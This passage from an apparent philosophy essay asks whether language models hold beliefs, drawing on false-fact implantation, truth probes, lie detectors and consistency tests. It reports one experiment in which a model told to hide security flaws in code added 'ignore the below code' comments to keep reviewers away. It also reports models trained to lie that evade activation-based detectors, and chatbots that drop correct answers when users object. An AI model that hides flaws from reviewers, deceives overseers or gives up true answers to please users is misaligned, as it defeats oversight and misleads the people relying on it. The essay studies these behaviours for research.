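The most instructive failure was an attempt to make a model believe a false law of gravity. According to Newton, gravity weakens with the square of distance, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong. Wang and colleagues trained the model Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube, so at twice the distance it is an eighth as strong. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose Newton's.

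The false inverse cube law conflicts with much of what the model has read. Under Newton's inverse square law, the time a planet takes to go round the sun is proportional to its distance from the sun raised to the power 1.5. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 5.2^1.5, or about 12, Earth years, which it does. Under an inverse cube law the power would be 2, and Jupiter's year would last about 27 Earth years. Circular orbits would also be unstable, so a slight nudge would send a planet spiralling inwards or outwards. Anybody who accepted the law and thought it through would have to give up most of astronomy, whereas accepting a new baking temperature for cakes would mean revising far fewer beliefs.

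This fits Dennett's claim that beliefs come in groups, but there may be a simpler explanation. Newton's law appears many thousands of times in the model's original training data, and the later training may not have included enough false documents to outweigh this. Slocum and colleagues found that more documents helped with blatant errors. They also measured how much probability the original model assigned to the false answer in a choice between it and the true one. Across the 24 facts, this probability accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation on most measures of success. It could reflect how often a claim appears in the training data, how well the claim fits with others, or both.

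Using Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion, we might say that the model believes the inverse cube law, because it uses that law to solve problems, but holds the opinion that Newton's law is true, because it chooses Newton's when it has to judge between the two. The distinction also applies to people, such as someone who insists that flying is safe but takes the train whenever she can. But it would be odd to say that someone has a belief about gravity when asked to do physics and loses it when asked to discuss physics. Dennett might prefer to say that the model's behaviour doesn't support any precise attribution of belief. Harman could say that each law has part of the conceptual role that a full belief about gravity would have.

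In another experiment, Wang and colleagues found a sharper conflict between what a model did and what it said. They trained the model to accept the false claim that human reviewers skip any code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code", then told it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The model sometimes added such comments, as if it expected them to keep reviewers away. Yet when asked to compare the claim with the truth, it nearly always recognised that the claim was false. Putting the claim in the model's instructions instead of training the model on it had the same effect on its code. A model can evidently act on a claim it has been given without being convinced of it, so action alone is a poor test of belief.

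*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which repeats some of these experiments, suggests that language models have no crisp beliefs, only "belief-like behavioral tendencies". An interpretationist may wonder whether people have anything more. But people's tendencies usually agree well enough for us to speak of a single belief, while the model's tendencies in the gravity experiment don't.

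### How far a false fact spreads

If beliefs come in groups, implanting one should change related beliefs and leave unrelated ones alone. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests this with probes. A model that learns astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025, for example, should find it more likely that publishers will update astronomy textbooks in 2026. A model with 3 billion weights consistently changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion weights mostly left unrelated beliefs alone, but didn't always change related ones much.

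*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The training affected their answers less as questions moved further from the subjects of the conversations, but it still influenced their results on a practical task that measured gender bias. Opinions spread in people in roughly this way, though the findings don't show whether the model inferred one opinion from another or picked them up together because the same people tend to hold them.

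A belief can also affect what its owner learns next, which a sentence stored in isolation couldn't do. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing the principles meant to guide their behaviour, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Similarly, two children whose parents refuse to buy them sweets may draw different lessons if one has heard that sweets are bad for teeth and the other that they are a waste of money.

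### One model for any false fact

Training a new model for every false fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* to train one model that would accept any fact placed between special labels in its instructions. They trained it on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact between the labels before each document, and then tested it on facts left out of training.

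An ordinary model given a false fact in its instructions may act on it, but its output almost always identifies the source. Sutradhar and Roger therefore counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the labels or the instructions, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9 per cent of the time. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65 per cent. Training on 10,000 raised it to 86 per cent, an average of roughly 10 percentage points for each further tenfold increase in facts.

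The new model also used a false fact it had been told in a programming task and in answering a question about statistics, cited nonexistent authorities to support it, and dismissed the true account as out of date. This is the Alfonso outcome, in which the rest of the system fills in whatever would support the false sentence.

But the model gave in more easily than one trained on documents about a single fact. In one test, when the experimenters asked whether it was sure and then told it that authoritative sources said the opposite, it resisted better than the original model but not as well as the single-fact models. Blatantly false claims, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, were again the hardest.

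Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using facts without mentioning where they came from. This raised its scores, and on some tests it did as well as the models trained on one fact each. They acknowledged that the reward may have taught it not to mention the source without strengthening its belief in the fact. Similarly, if a man learns not to say "the surgeon told me" when he talks about having a brother, we would need other evidence to conclude that he believes he has one.

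To look for such evidence, they used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up while the model answered. These words came up far more when the original model processed a false fact than when the trained model did. In the trained model, they were about as rare as when it recalled something true. This counts against the idea that the trained model internally marks the fact as false, but it doesn't show that the model treats the fact as true in every other respect. The experiments also covered only fairly small models, with at most 27 billion weights.

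They also tested whether the training had damaged the models' general ability to tell real things from fictional ones. The test items included Hogwarts and places that the experimenters had made up. Models trained on documents about a single false fact got worse at this. The model trained on many facts at once kept most of the ability, perhaps because it had learned to accept odd claims only when they came with the labels. So a false belief may seem secure partly because the model has become worse at judging what is real in general.

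### Models and patients

Editing weights is the closer parallel to Dennett's operation, and it failed much as he would have expected. Training on documents is more like a misleading education. It works best when the documents supply reasons, consequences and a variety of settings, which Dennett said the surgeon would also have to supply. Yet the physical change needn't be large. Slocum and colleagues found that they could implant the facts with updates of the simplest mathematical form, like the change to W above, if they made ten passes through the documents instead of one. The direct edits therefore probably failed because they aimed at one association, not because they changed too little.

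None of this shows that the trained models contain a sentence about cakes. If a small change to the weights makes a model use 450°F in recipes, safety advice and budgets, Harman has some reason to look for a state with that conceptual role. But that state might be spread over many parts of the model, with nothing corresponding to "cake" or "oven". Dennett can attribute the belief in either case, at least if the model maintains it when challenged.

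The comparison with people is weakest in what happens after reflection. Once the patient has realised that he is an only child, he should go on knowing it. But talking to a language model doesn't change its weights, so a model that recognises Newton's law in one conversation will start the next as likely as before to use the inverse cube law. It therefore behaves like neither a person who is convinced of the false law nor one who has been corrected. Experimenters can also put the same question to fresh copies of a model hundreds of times and report a percentage, which they can't do with a patient because he will remember the earlier questions.

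People also care where their information comes from. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular, and this made hardly any difference to what the models accepted. A patient who found himself believing he had a brother would want to know who had told him, and would trust a birth certificate more than a rumour. He could also check by ringing his parents or going to Cleveland. The models in these experiments had only their training text to draw on, including the 40,000 documents that misled them, and could not test a claim about baking by making a cake.

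## Looking for stored beliefs inside a language model

A surgeon who could write a belief into a brain should also be able to read one there. Nobody can do this with a person, but researchers can record every activation in a language model as it processes a sentence. Some use probes to look for a pattern in these activations that separates the sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Slocum and colleagues used such probes on models in which they had implanted facts.

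### Building a truth probe

The experimenter starts with statements that are uncontroversially true or false, in roughly equal numbers. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used a collection by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that includes "Tripoli is a city in Libya", which is true, and "Alan Turing invented the power loom", which is false. The experimenter runs each statement through the model and records the activations at the last word, because information in these models passes only from earlier words to later ones. The activations at the first word of "The earth is round" therefore contain nothing about roundness. The experimenter also chooses a layer, one of the model's successive stages of calculation, and it is usually a late one.

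The next step is to fit a classifier to the recordings. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total x into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. A statement with activations of 1.5 and 1 would have a total of 2 and a score of 0.88. One with activations of 0.5 and 3 would have a total of −2 and a score of 0.12. The experimenter adjusts the weights until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. The weights then define a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements whose activations lie further along it get higher scores. Real models have thousands of activations at each word, and Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network instead of a linear probe, but they also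 trained it to separate true statements from false ones.

A probe might succeed on statements about cities by learning something specific to cities, so experimenters test it on a subject omitted from its training. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta with 33 billion weights. The probes' accuracy on the omitted subject ranged from 69 per cent for chemical elements to 97 per cent for capital cities, though the statements about capitals overlapped considerably with another set about cities.

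Then they added "not" to some of the statements. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

| Statements in the test | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated facts, with no negations in training | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated facts, after training on negated statements about companies | 53% | 57% | 60% |
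| Companies | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Negated companies, with no negations in training | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Negated companies, after training on negated facts | 57% | 63% | 60% |

The first probes did worse than chance on negated facts. A probe that was right about 82 per cent of ordinary statements and ignored "not" would be right about only 18 per cent of negated ones. The first probes scored between 18 per cent and chance, as if they partly ignored the word. Training probes on examples of negation didn't help much, even though these probes had also trained on the unnegated versions of the test statements.

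Levinstein and Herrmann compared this with a failure in image recognition. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to tell grass from sand, and will then label a cow on a beach as a camel. A truth probe is especially prone to this kind of mistake, because its builders can only use statements they can label with confidence, and nearly every such truth is also widely believed, easy to check online and accepted in textbooks. Adding negations rules out one property the probe might detect instead of truth, but not these others. We would like to use a probe on disputed questions, such as whether a higher minimum wage increases unemployment, but nothing in its training determines whether it would respond to truth or to textbook opinion. Dennett's marsh-dwellers were in a similar position with "glug", since every sample they had met was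 both methane and a hydrocarbon.

Even a probe that responded to truth might not reveal what the model believed. Levinstein and Herrmann imagined someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle thinks, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares based on his own predictions.

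### A probe without labels

An earlier method avoided labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They took yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and had the model read each one with the answer "Yes" and again with the answer "No". For each pair, a linear probe gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and a probability p⁻ that the "No" version is. The method, called contrast-consistent search, adjusts the probe to make the following sum, or loss, as small as possible on average:

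[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises low confidence. Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". The first term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.10. Giving 0.5 to both would produce a loss of 0.25, all from the second term, and giving zero to both would produce a loss of 1, all from the first. A confident and consistent pair such as 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001.

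The loss is the same if we swap the two probabilities, so it doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale stands for truth. For simplicity, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling scored better, which means that no probe could score below 50 per cent. They also had to stop the probe from merely detecting which version ended in "Yes", so they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from the activations of each one, and did the same for "No".

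Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for any general bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and probes trained with labels 83.7 per cent. When the prompt for one model, UnifiedQA, began with some wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The model seemed to still represent the right answers internally when it gave wrong ones.

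Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations. The probes had very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At the last layer, the average probability was 0.968 for sentences without "not" and 0.035 for sentences with it. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", despite the subtraction meant to hide it. Exactly one sentence in each pair contained the word, so the probabilities were confident and added up to almost exactly one.

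They accepted that there might be a better way to hide the word, but they thought the method had a deeper problem. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a sentence is both true and widely believed, there is a 30 per cent chance that it is either false or not widely believed. These two probabilities add up to one just as the probabilities of truth and falsehood do, so consistency can't distinguish truth from many other properties. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly points out that once we remove the most conspicuous difference between the paired sentences, the next most conspicuous one may not be knowledge.

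### Four conditions

A language model may have no stored beliefs for a probe to find. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued that a bare language model only predicts which words will follow which others, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann replied that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, and tracking the truth was one way to do that. Likewise, a model might predict text better by tracking what is true. Whether any model does so is an empirical question, and to answer it we need to know what we are looking for.

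In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions and say that the better an internal state meets them, the more useful it is to think of that state as a belief.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | It counts "Paris is in France" as true |
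| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rewording | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same reading |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works on every subject | A probe trained on cities also works on plants |
| Use | The model draws on the state, in the way it would draw on a belief, to produce its output | Altering the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" changes its advice about going out in the rain |

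Azaria and Mitchell looked only for accuracy, and Burns and colleagues only for a kind of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein argued that neither criterion is enough to identify a belief, because too many other properties satisfy each one.

The accuracy condition resembles Dennett's rule that we should start by attributing truths to a believer. It has the same weakness, because false beliefs have to be accounted for later. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given what it had read. They judged this much harder to test, but added that it might suit models trained on specially written text. The models that learned from 40,000 documents that cakes should be baked at 450°F seem to be such a case. Their belief is false, but anyone who had read only those documents would share it.

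Herrmann and Levinstein knew of some weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed from the direction for negated statements about the same cities. A model might therefore represent truth in several unconnected ways. Herrmann and Levinstein would then say that it has beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of belief. Dennett would have no reason to object, as long as the model behaved consistently. Uniformity matters more on Harman's view, because Ned's "if" has to join beliefs about conferences to beliefs about Paul. If the two kinds of belief had quite different forms, something would have to convert one into the other before he could reason with both.

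To test whether a model uses an internal state, experimenters change the state and see how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, then shifted its activations along the supposed direction of truth. If this systematically makes the model's answers worse, the model was probably using that direction. But a state that only controlled whether the model was about to output "true" or "false" would pass the same test. The umbrella example is more demanding because the model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, so neither "true" nor "false" occurs in the answer. If the altered model recommends the newspaper, the state affects its advice as a belief about umbrellas would. Herrmann and Levinstein admitted that nobody yet had comprehensive tests of this sort, because nobody understood well enough how models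 produce their text.

This condition fits both Dennett's and Harman's views. Dennett held that an inner feature represents something only through its role in regulating behaviour, and Harman held that explicit beliefs are causes. They would disagree about what to conclude if no state met the conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein thought it would then be much less helpful to attribute beliefs to language models. Dennett wrote that only the success of the intentional stance can confirm that a belief exists, so for him a failed search inside the model would not settle whether it has beliefs.

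Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to look inside the model because they thought its behaviour offered too little evidence. Economists can find out how likely someone thinks an event is by offering her bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not want them. This reason has weakened now that models do work such as writing software, which gives an interpreter more behaviour to explain. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets aside whether interpretationism is the right account of belief and asks whether the beliefs we attribute to models help predict what they do. It also cites evidence of incoherence, including models acting differently when a problem is reworded and acting in ways that don't match their stated beliefs. Such results count against attributing definite beliefs to a model, whether or not a probe finds a neat direction inside it.

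### Lies and brain scans

Much of the interest in probes comes from the hope of catching a model that says one thing and believes another. To test a lie detector, researchers need models that believe the opposite of what they say. *Did you lie* reports that most existing models trained for such tests don't. The researchers trained 13 new ones and checked their written reasoning for evidence of the contrary belief. When models were instructed to lie, detectors worked better on the more capable ones. Every detector based on activations, or on the probabilities the model gave to words, did much worse on models trained to lie. *Did you lie* concludes that existing detectors can't support confident claims that a model is lying, though they may be useful in combination with other methods.

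This difference makes it doubtful that the detectors were finding belief. An instruction to lie is part of the model's input, so a detector could succeed by responding to traces of the instruction. A model trained to lie receives no such instruction, although what it says may conflict just as much with what it believes.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they decode brain scans. Usually, a scanner measures activity at many sites in the brain while a person looks at pictures, and a computer learns which patterns go with labels such as "face" or "house", then tries to label new patterns. *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, 2022) proposes that this counts as mind reading only if the computer's predictions use nothing but neural data and the person isn't deliberately producing symbols at the time. Under the second condition, paralysed patients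 who answer "yes" by counting backwards to raise their brain activity are communicating, so decoding their answers isn't mind reading. Truth probes meet a version of the first condition, because their input is activations and not text. But in both cases the labels describe what the experimenter presented, so a successful classifier may have learned about the picture or the statement and not about what the subject thinks of it. Experimenters have a great advantage with language models, because they can alter an exact pattern of activations and run the same model again from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person.

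### From concepts to propositions

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious search in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Even if we know which proposition the system represents, we still need to know whether it takes the proposition to be true or is trying to make it true.

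Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a record of all of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might list, in order, the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of moving it there, and the move itself. A complete log would be endless, since anything that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. He suggests including only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes.

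Existing methods fall well short of this. One, the sparse auto-encoder, is a second network that represents a model's activations as a short list of active features. In work on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest auto-encoder had 34 million features, of which only about a hundred were active at once. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs had features of their own. A log of active features might contain "Australia" and "hot", but we couldn't tell from it whether the model took Australia to be hot.

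Feng and colleagues came closer with probes that detect the parts of a proposition and then the connections between them. Suppose a model is given a text saying that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France. One probe detects the names, another detects the countries, and a third matches each name to its country, using the fact that the activations for the two have similar values in one part of the activation space. The researchers can then reconstruct the proposition that Greg lives in Italy and distinguish it from the proposition that Anna does.

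This is the best evidence here for something like a mental sentence, because the representation has separable parts and what it represents depends on how they are joined. But it represents what a passage says, which the model may not believe. A model can track where the characters in a story live without believing that they exist. The method also works only for the kinds of names and relations that the researchers chose beforehand.

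The facts a model stores seem less like sentences. Chalmers cites experiments on models edited to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model didn't supply the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called". If the model had stored a mental sentence with separate parts for the tower and the city, a prompt about either one should retrieve it. But people also find some facts easier to recall in one direction, so a sentence might be present and hard to retrieve.

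Chalmers doesn't claim that a system must have a language of thought to have attitudes to propositions, and he would extend a thin version of them even to thermostats. But to write a thought log we would need a theory of which physical or computational facts give a system which attitudes, and he accepts that nobody has a complete one. Dennett and Harman disagreed about which facts those are. Dennett and Fodor argued over a chess program. Given the same code, someone following Dennett might log the belief that it should get its queen out early, while someone following Fodor would log only the positions it computes with.

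### Words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger used to look for words such as "false" in their trained model, bears more directly on explicit belief. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how strongly a pattern of activations tends to make the model produce that word, immediately or later. It averages this effect over a thousand texts to pick out patterns that could lead to the word in many situations.

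In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced only the soccer part of the activations with the corresponding part for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". In another experiment, the model had to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only about the painting.

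These representations make up a small part of the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues divided the pattern for each concept into a part that the lens could detect and a remainder. The detectable part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the pattern. Yet when they swapped just that part for another concept's, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. With the detectable part suppressed, the model could still write fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning.

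So at least some of what the model reports depends on identifiable inner states that experimenters can swap. Harman's behaviourist would find this sort of evidence awkward, and the "nine" resembles the 107 that Ned has to keep in mind while he adds up his bill. But "nine" by itself is neither true nor false. The same word could appear if the model judged that 3² is nine, wondered whether it was, or supposed it for the sake of argument. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it can't show a whole proposition.

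The lens also doesn't find everything that Harman would count as explicit. When the model continued a story set in the past, the word "past" never appeared in the lens, though the model used the right tense. When the researchers asked when the events took place, the word appeared in the lens as the model read the same story. Some state kept the tense right in both cases. Harman's explicit beliefs needn't be conscious, so his account doesn't require them to be ready for report.

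### A tick in the margin

A direction that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions would be an inner vehicle, a physical feature of the model that marks sentences as true and affects what the model does. Finding one would be good evidence that the model has some explicit attitudes. But the mark would be more like a tick than a sentence. A tick beside "Paris is in France" has no parts that stand for Paris or France, and it looks the same beside "seven is larger than two". Whatever represents Paris as being in France must be somewhere else in the activations, and it might resemble a map or have no separable parts.

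Harman's argument from Ned's conference depends on those parts. A probe that worked on Ned might show that he believes Paul will come if there is a conference, but it wouldn't show how he gets from that belief to wanting a conference, the step that seems to require a mental "if".

A high score from a truth probe also doesn't show that the model had the belief before anyone asked, because the experimenter has to give the model a sentence to read. If "104 + 3 = 107" gets a high score, the model may have stored the sum or worked it out while reading. Chalmers distinguishes active judgements, which would be in a network's activations, from lasting beliefs, which would be in its weights. A truth probe reads only the activations, so even if it found that a model judged thousands of sums correctly, that wouldn't show that the model had stored any of them.

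## When a person and a chatbot give the same answer

A chatbot's weights and activations have no one-to-one counterparts in a human brain, so a truth probe that worked on the chatbot would not work on a person. If the two share a belief, they must do so without having any internal mechanisms in common. Dennett used an example about machines that recognise faces to argue that this is possible, in his reply to Arbib and Gunderson, two critics of his first book.

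### Two ways to recognise a face

Suppose two teams each build a face recogniser. One team's machine scores every face against labels such as "balding", "snub-nosed" and "lantern-jawed", then compares the scores with a master list for the faces it has scanned before. The other team's machine adjusts each picture to a standard size and angle and checks it against stored templates. One machine may be electronic and the other hydraulic. When a familiar face appears, both print "I have seen this face before".

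Dennett thought we could judge face-recognising machines without studying many of them, because anyone who understands what recognition is already knows roughly what such a machine should do. It should answer questions about the faces in front of it and use what it recognises in any other tasks it has. If two machines do this well, we will often attribute the same beliefs to them, such as the belief that a certain face has appeared more than once, even if they share no design features or materials. A biologist might prefer one machine because its parts behave like neurons, and an engineer might prefer the other because it is cheap and sturdy, but neither preference is relevant to which machine recognises faces.

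This was also an argument against functionalists who thought two believers share a belief when they are in the same state of the same program. Dennett's machines may have no program in common, and the only description that picks out both their inner states may be that each is the state of believing one has seen this face before.

But the machines will make different mistakes. The one that uses labels may confuse two strangers because both are bald and snub-nosed, while the one that uses templates may fail to recognise a man who has grown a beard. Dennett's claim is most convincing for the faces that both machines handle well. The more often their answers differ, the less they share overall.

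On Harman's view, two thinkers share a belief to the degree that their states have similar conceptual roles, as with Ned and Paul's opinions about mechonetics. If somebody asks both machines whether the man they saw yesterday was bald, the first can look up the label, but the second has only a picture and can't answer unless its builders gave it some way of getting "bald" out of a picture. So the two states have the same role when a face reappears and different roles when someone asks about it, and Harman could say that the machines share the belief to some extent. Dennett would also distinguish the machines, attributing a belief about baldness only to the one that answers the question. The two views disagree only about inner differences that never affect what the machines do.

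### Canberra

Someone asks a woman and a chatbot "What is the capital of Australia?", and both reply "Canberra". The woman learned this at school and has driven to Canberra from Sydney. The chatbot's developers trained it on a great deal of text in which "Canberra" appears near "capital" and "Australia".

Dennett required that believers mostly believe truths, and in *Brainstorms* he also held that speakers must normally believe what they say. We can therefore ask anyone who makes an assertion for evidence that it is true and for evidence in her behaviour that she believes it. The chatbot can provide the first kind of evidence at least as fully as the woman can, but it has more trouble with the second because most of what it does is produce more words.

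A single question and answer settle very little. Dennett made a similar point about the experiments of B. F. Skinner, who hoped to find laws connecting stimuli with movements. If an experimenter straps a mathematician into a chair so that he can move only his head, shows him a card that asks for seven times five, and gives him one button marked 35 and another marked 34, the mathematician will press 35 with his forehead. The result can look like a law about marks on cards and head movements only because the experimenter has arranged for just one movement to count as giving the right answer.

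Dennett's other example was a mouse trained to take four steps and press a bar with its nose. If we move the bar an inch further away, so that four steps no longer reach it, we expect the mouse to take a fifth step, not to jab its nose into empty air. The plain question about Australia is rather like the mathematician's chair, because a believer and a system that has merely learned which words go together would both naturally reply "Canberra". To tell them apart, we have to change the question, as we moved the bar, so that word association alone no longer gives the right answer.

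The woman would probably follow the signs to Canberra if she wanted to watch a parliamentary debate, and disagree if a friend told her that the capital was Sydney. On Harman's view, all this is part of the role that gives her belief its content. The chatbot's state plays much of the same role. The chatbot can infer that most foreign embassies are in Canberra, and it may connect the city with thousands of facts she has never heard, such as the name of the American architect who planned it. Many current chatbots can also read a photograph of a road sign or book a train ticket, so the role is no longer limited to moving from words to words, though it still includes no memory of having been to Canberra.

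We would normally say that a schoolboy believes Canberra is the capital of Australia even if he only memorised a list of capitals for a test and couldn't find Australia on a map. But if sharing a belief depends on similarity of conceptual role, the woman may share more of her belief with the chatbot than with him. Anyone who wants to deny that the chatbot has the belief on Harman's grounds must therefore explain why some parts of the role, such as perception, matter more than the rest.

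### A hundred replies

An invented example can show how the intentional stance might distinguish the interpretation that the chatbot believes Canberra is Australia's capital from the interpretation that it says whatever the user expects. A researcher starts 100 separate conversations, 20 for each of five kinds of message, and counts how often the chatbot treats Canberra as the capital. In the remaining replies, it treats Sydney as the capital.

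| Kind of message | "It believes this" predicts | "It says what the user expects" predicts | Invented result: Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain question, reworded or in another language | Canberra | Canberra | 20 of 20 |
| A request to play someone who thinks the capital is Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | 0 of 20 |
| An errand that names no city, such as finding a hotel near the national parliament | Canberra | Canberra | 19 of 20 |
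| A user who insists it is Sydney and gets angry | Canberra | Sydney | 13 of 20 |
| An errand that takes it for granted that parliament is in Sydney | Canberra | Sydney | 16 of 20 |

The belief interpretation correctly predicts 20 + 20 + 19 + 13 + 16 = 88 of the 100 replies, and the other predicts 20 + 20 + 19 + 7 + 4 = 70. The two make the same predictions for the first three kinds of message, and both get 59 out of 60 right. They differ only on the last 40 replies, of which the belief interpretation predicts 29 and the other 11. If a researcher had asked only plain questions, both interpretations would have had perfect scores.

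Requests that assume the wrong city provide the most useful evidence. Suppose a user says she will be in Sydney all week and wants to spend her lunch hour watching a debate in the House of Representatives. If the chatbot warns her that the House is about three hours away by road, it has used the fact that the House is in Canberra, even though she didn't ask where it was and expected it to be in Sydney. Harman would also value this evidence, because the chatbot has combined the fact about Canberra with others about distance and lunch to change a plan.

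The rival interpretation still involves beliefs, though. A system can say what users expect only if it keeps track of what they expect. Someone who asks a plain question expects the right answer without knowing what it is, so the chatbot has to find that answer to please her. The seven replies in which the chatbot gave in to angry users could therefore come from a system that believes the capital is Canberra but prefers to avoid an argument.

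As with Gene and his umbrella, we can't tell what the chatbot believes from what it does unless we know what it wants, and we can't tell what it wants unless we know what it believes. We can usually break this circle for people and animals because we have a good idea of what they want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses for an animal, whereas nobody knows what drives a language model has, if any. In a conversation, the model's assertions are also its actions, so when it contradicts itself, there may be nothing else to show which assertion it believed. This is less of a problem with models that write software. If one reports that a program works but keeps looking for the bug, we have some reason to doubt that it believed its report.

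We can also explain the seven replies without mentioning what the chatbot wants. Developers often train chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Tools, agents and sycophantic things* recommends using both the intentional stance and the design stance on chatbots, and excessive agreement seems a good case for combining them. We can predict most of the replies by attributing the belief to the chatbot, and use what we know about its training to predict when its replies will contradict that belief.

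### Real tests of consistency

In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues ran something like the hostile part of this test on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They asked the models questions in mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers to agree with the objection in 58.2 per cent of cases. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5 per cent of all cases, and from right to wrong in 14.7 per cent.

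Changing a wrong answer after someone objects doesn't count against having believed it, since people do it too. Some changes from right to wrong may also be reasonable. Those changes were most common when the objection came with citations, and a student who gives up a correct answer because her opponent seems to have published evidence may have believed it until then. It would be harder to argue that a chatbot believed its answer if it gave the answer up only because the user was displeased.

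*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* treats each prompt as an instrument that may measure a hidden belief well or badly, whereas such tests usually treat each answer as the belief itself. We can judge a prompt by whether the answers it produces help predict what the model chooses in a decision problem. Suppose a model has to choose whether somebody should wait at home for a parcel. Waiting costs £10, and missing the parcel costs £30. If the model puts the chance of delivery at 80 per cent, going out has an expected cost of 0.8 × £30 = £24, so the model should choose waiting. At 20 per cent, the expected cost of going out is £6, so it should choose going out. If the model's choices follow its stated probabilities in this way, we have reason to think that both depend on the same estimate.

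Probabilities that models stated in words were relatively good measures, especially for highly capable models. This is better evidence of belief than a model repeating the same sentence, because the number predicts a different kind of output. But it doesn't show whether anything in the model resembles a sentence about parcels. The paper also acknowledges that decision problems cover only a small part of what people use language models for.

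### From answering to believing

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have the inner representations and robust dispositions to act that a system with beliefs and desires should have. They argue that language models meet the main conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. According to informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about. Structural theories require the relations among a system's states to mirror relations among the things they represent, and teleosemantic theories appeal to what a state has the function of tracking. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive.

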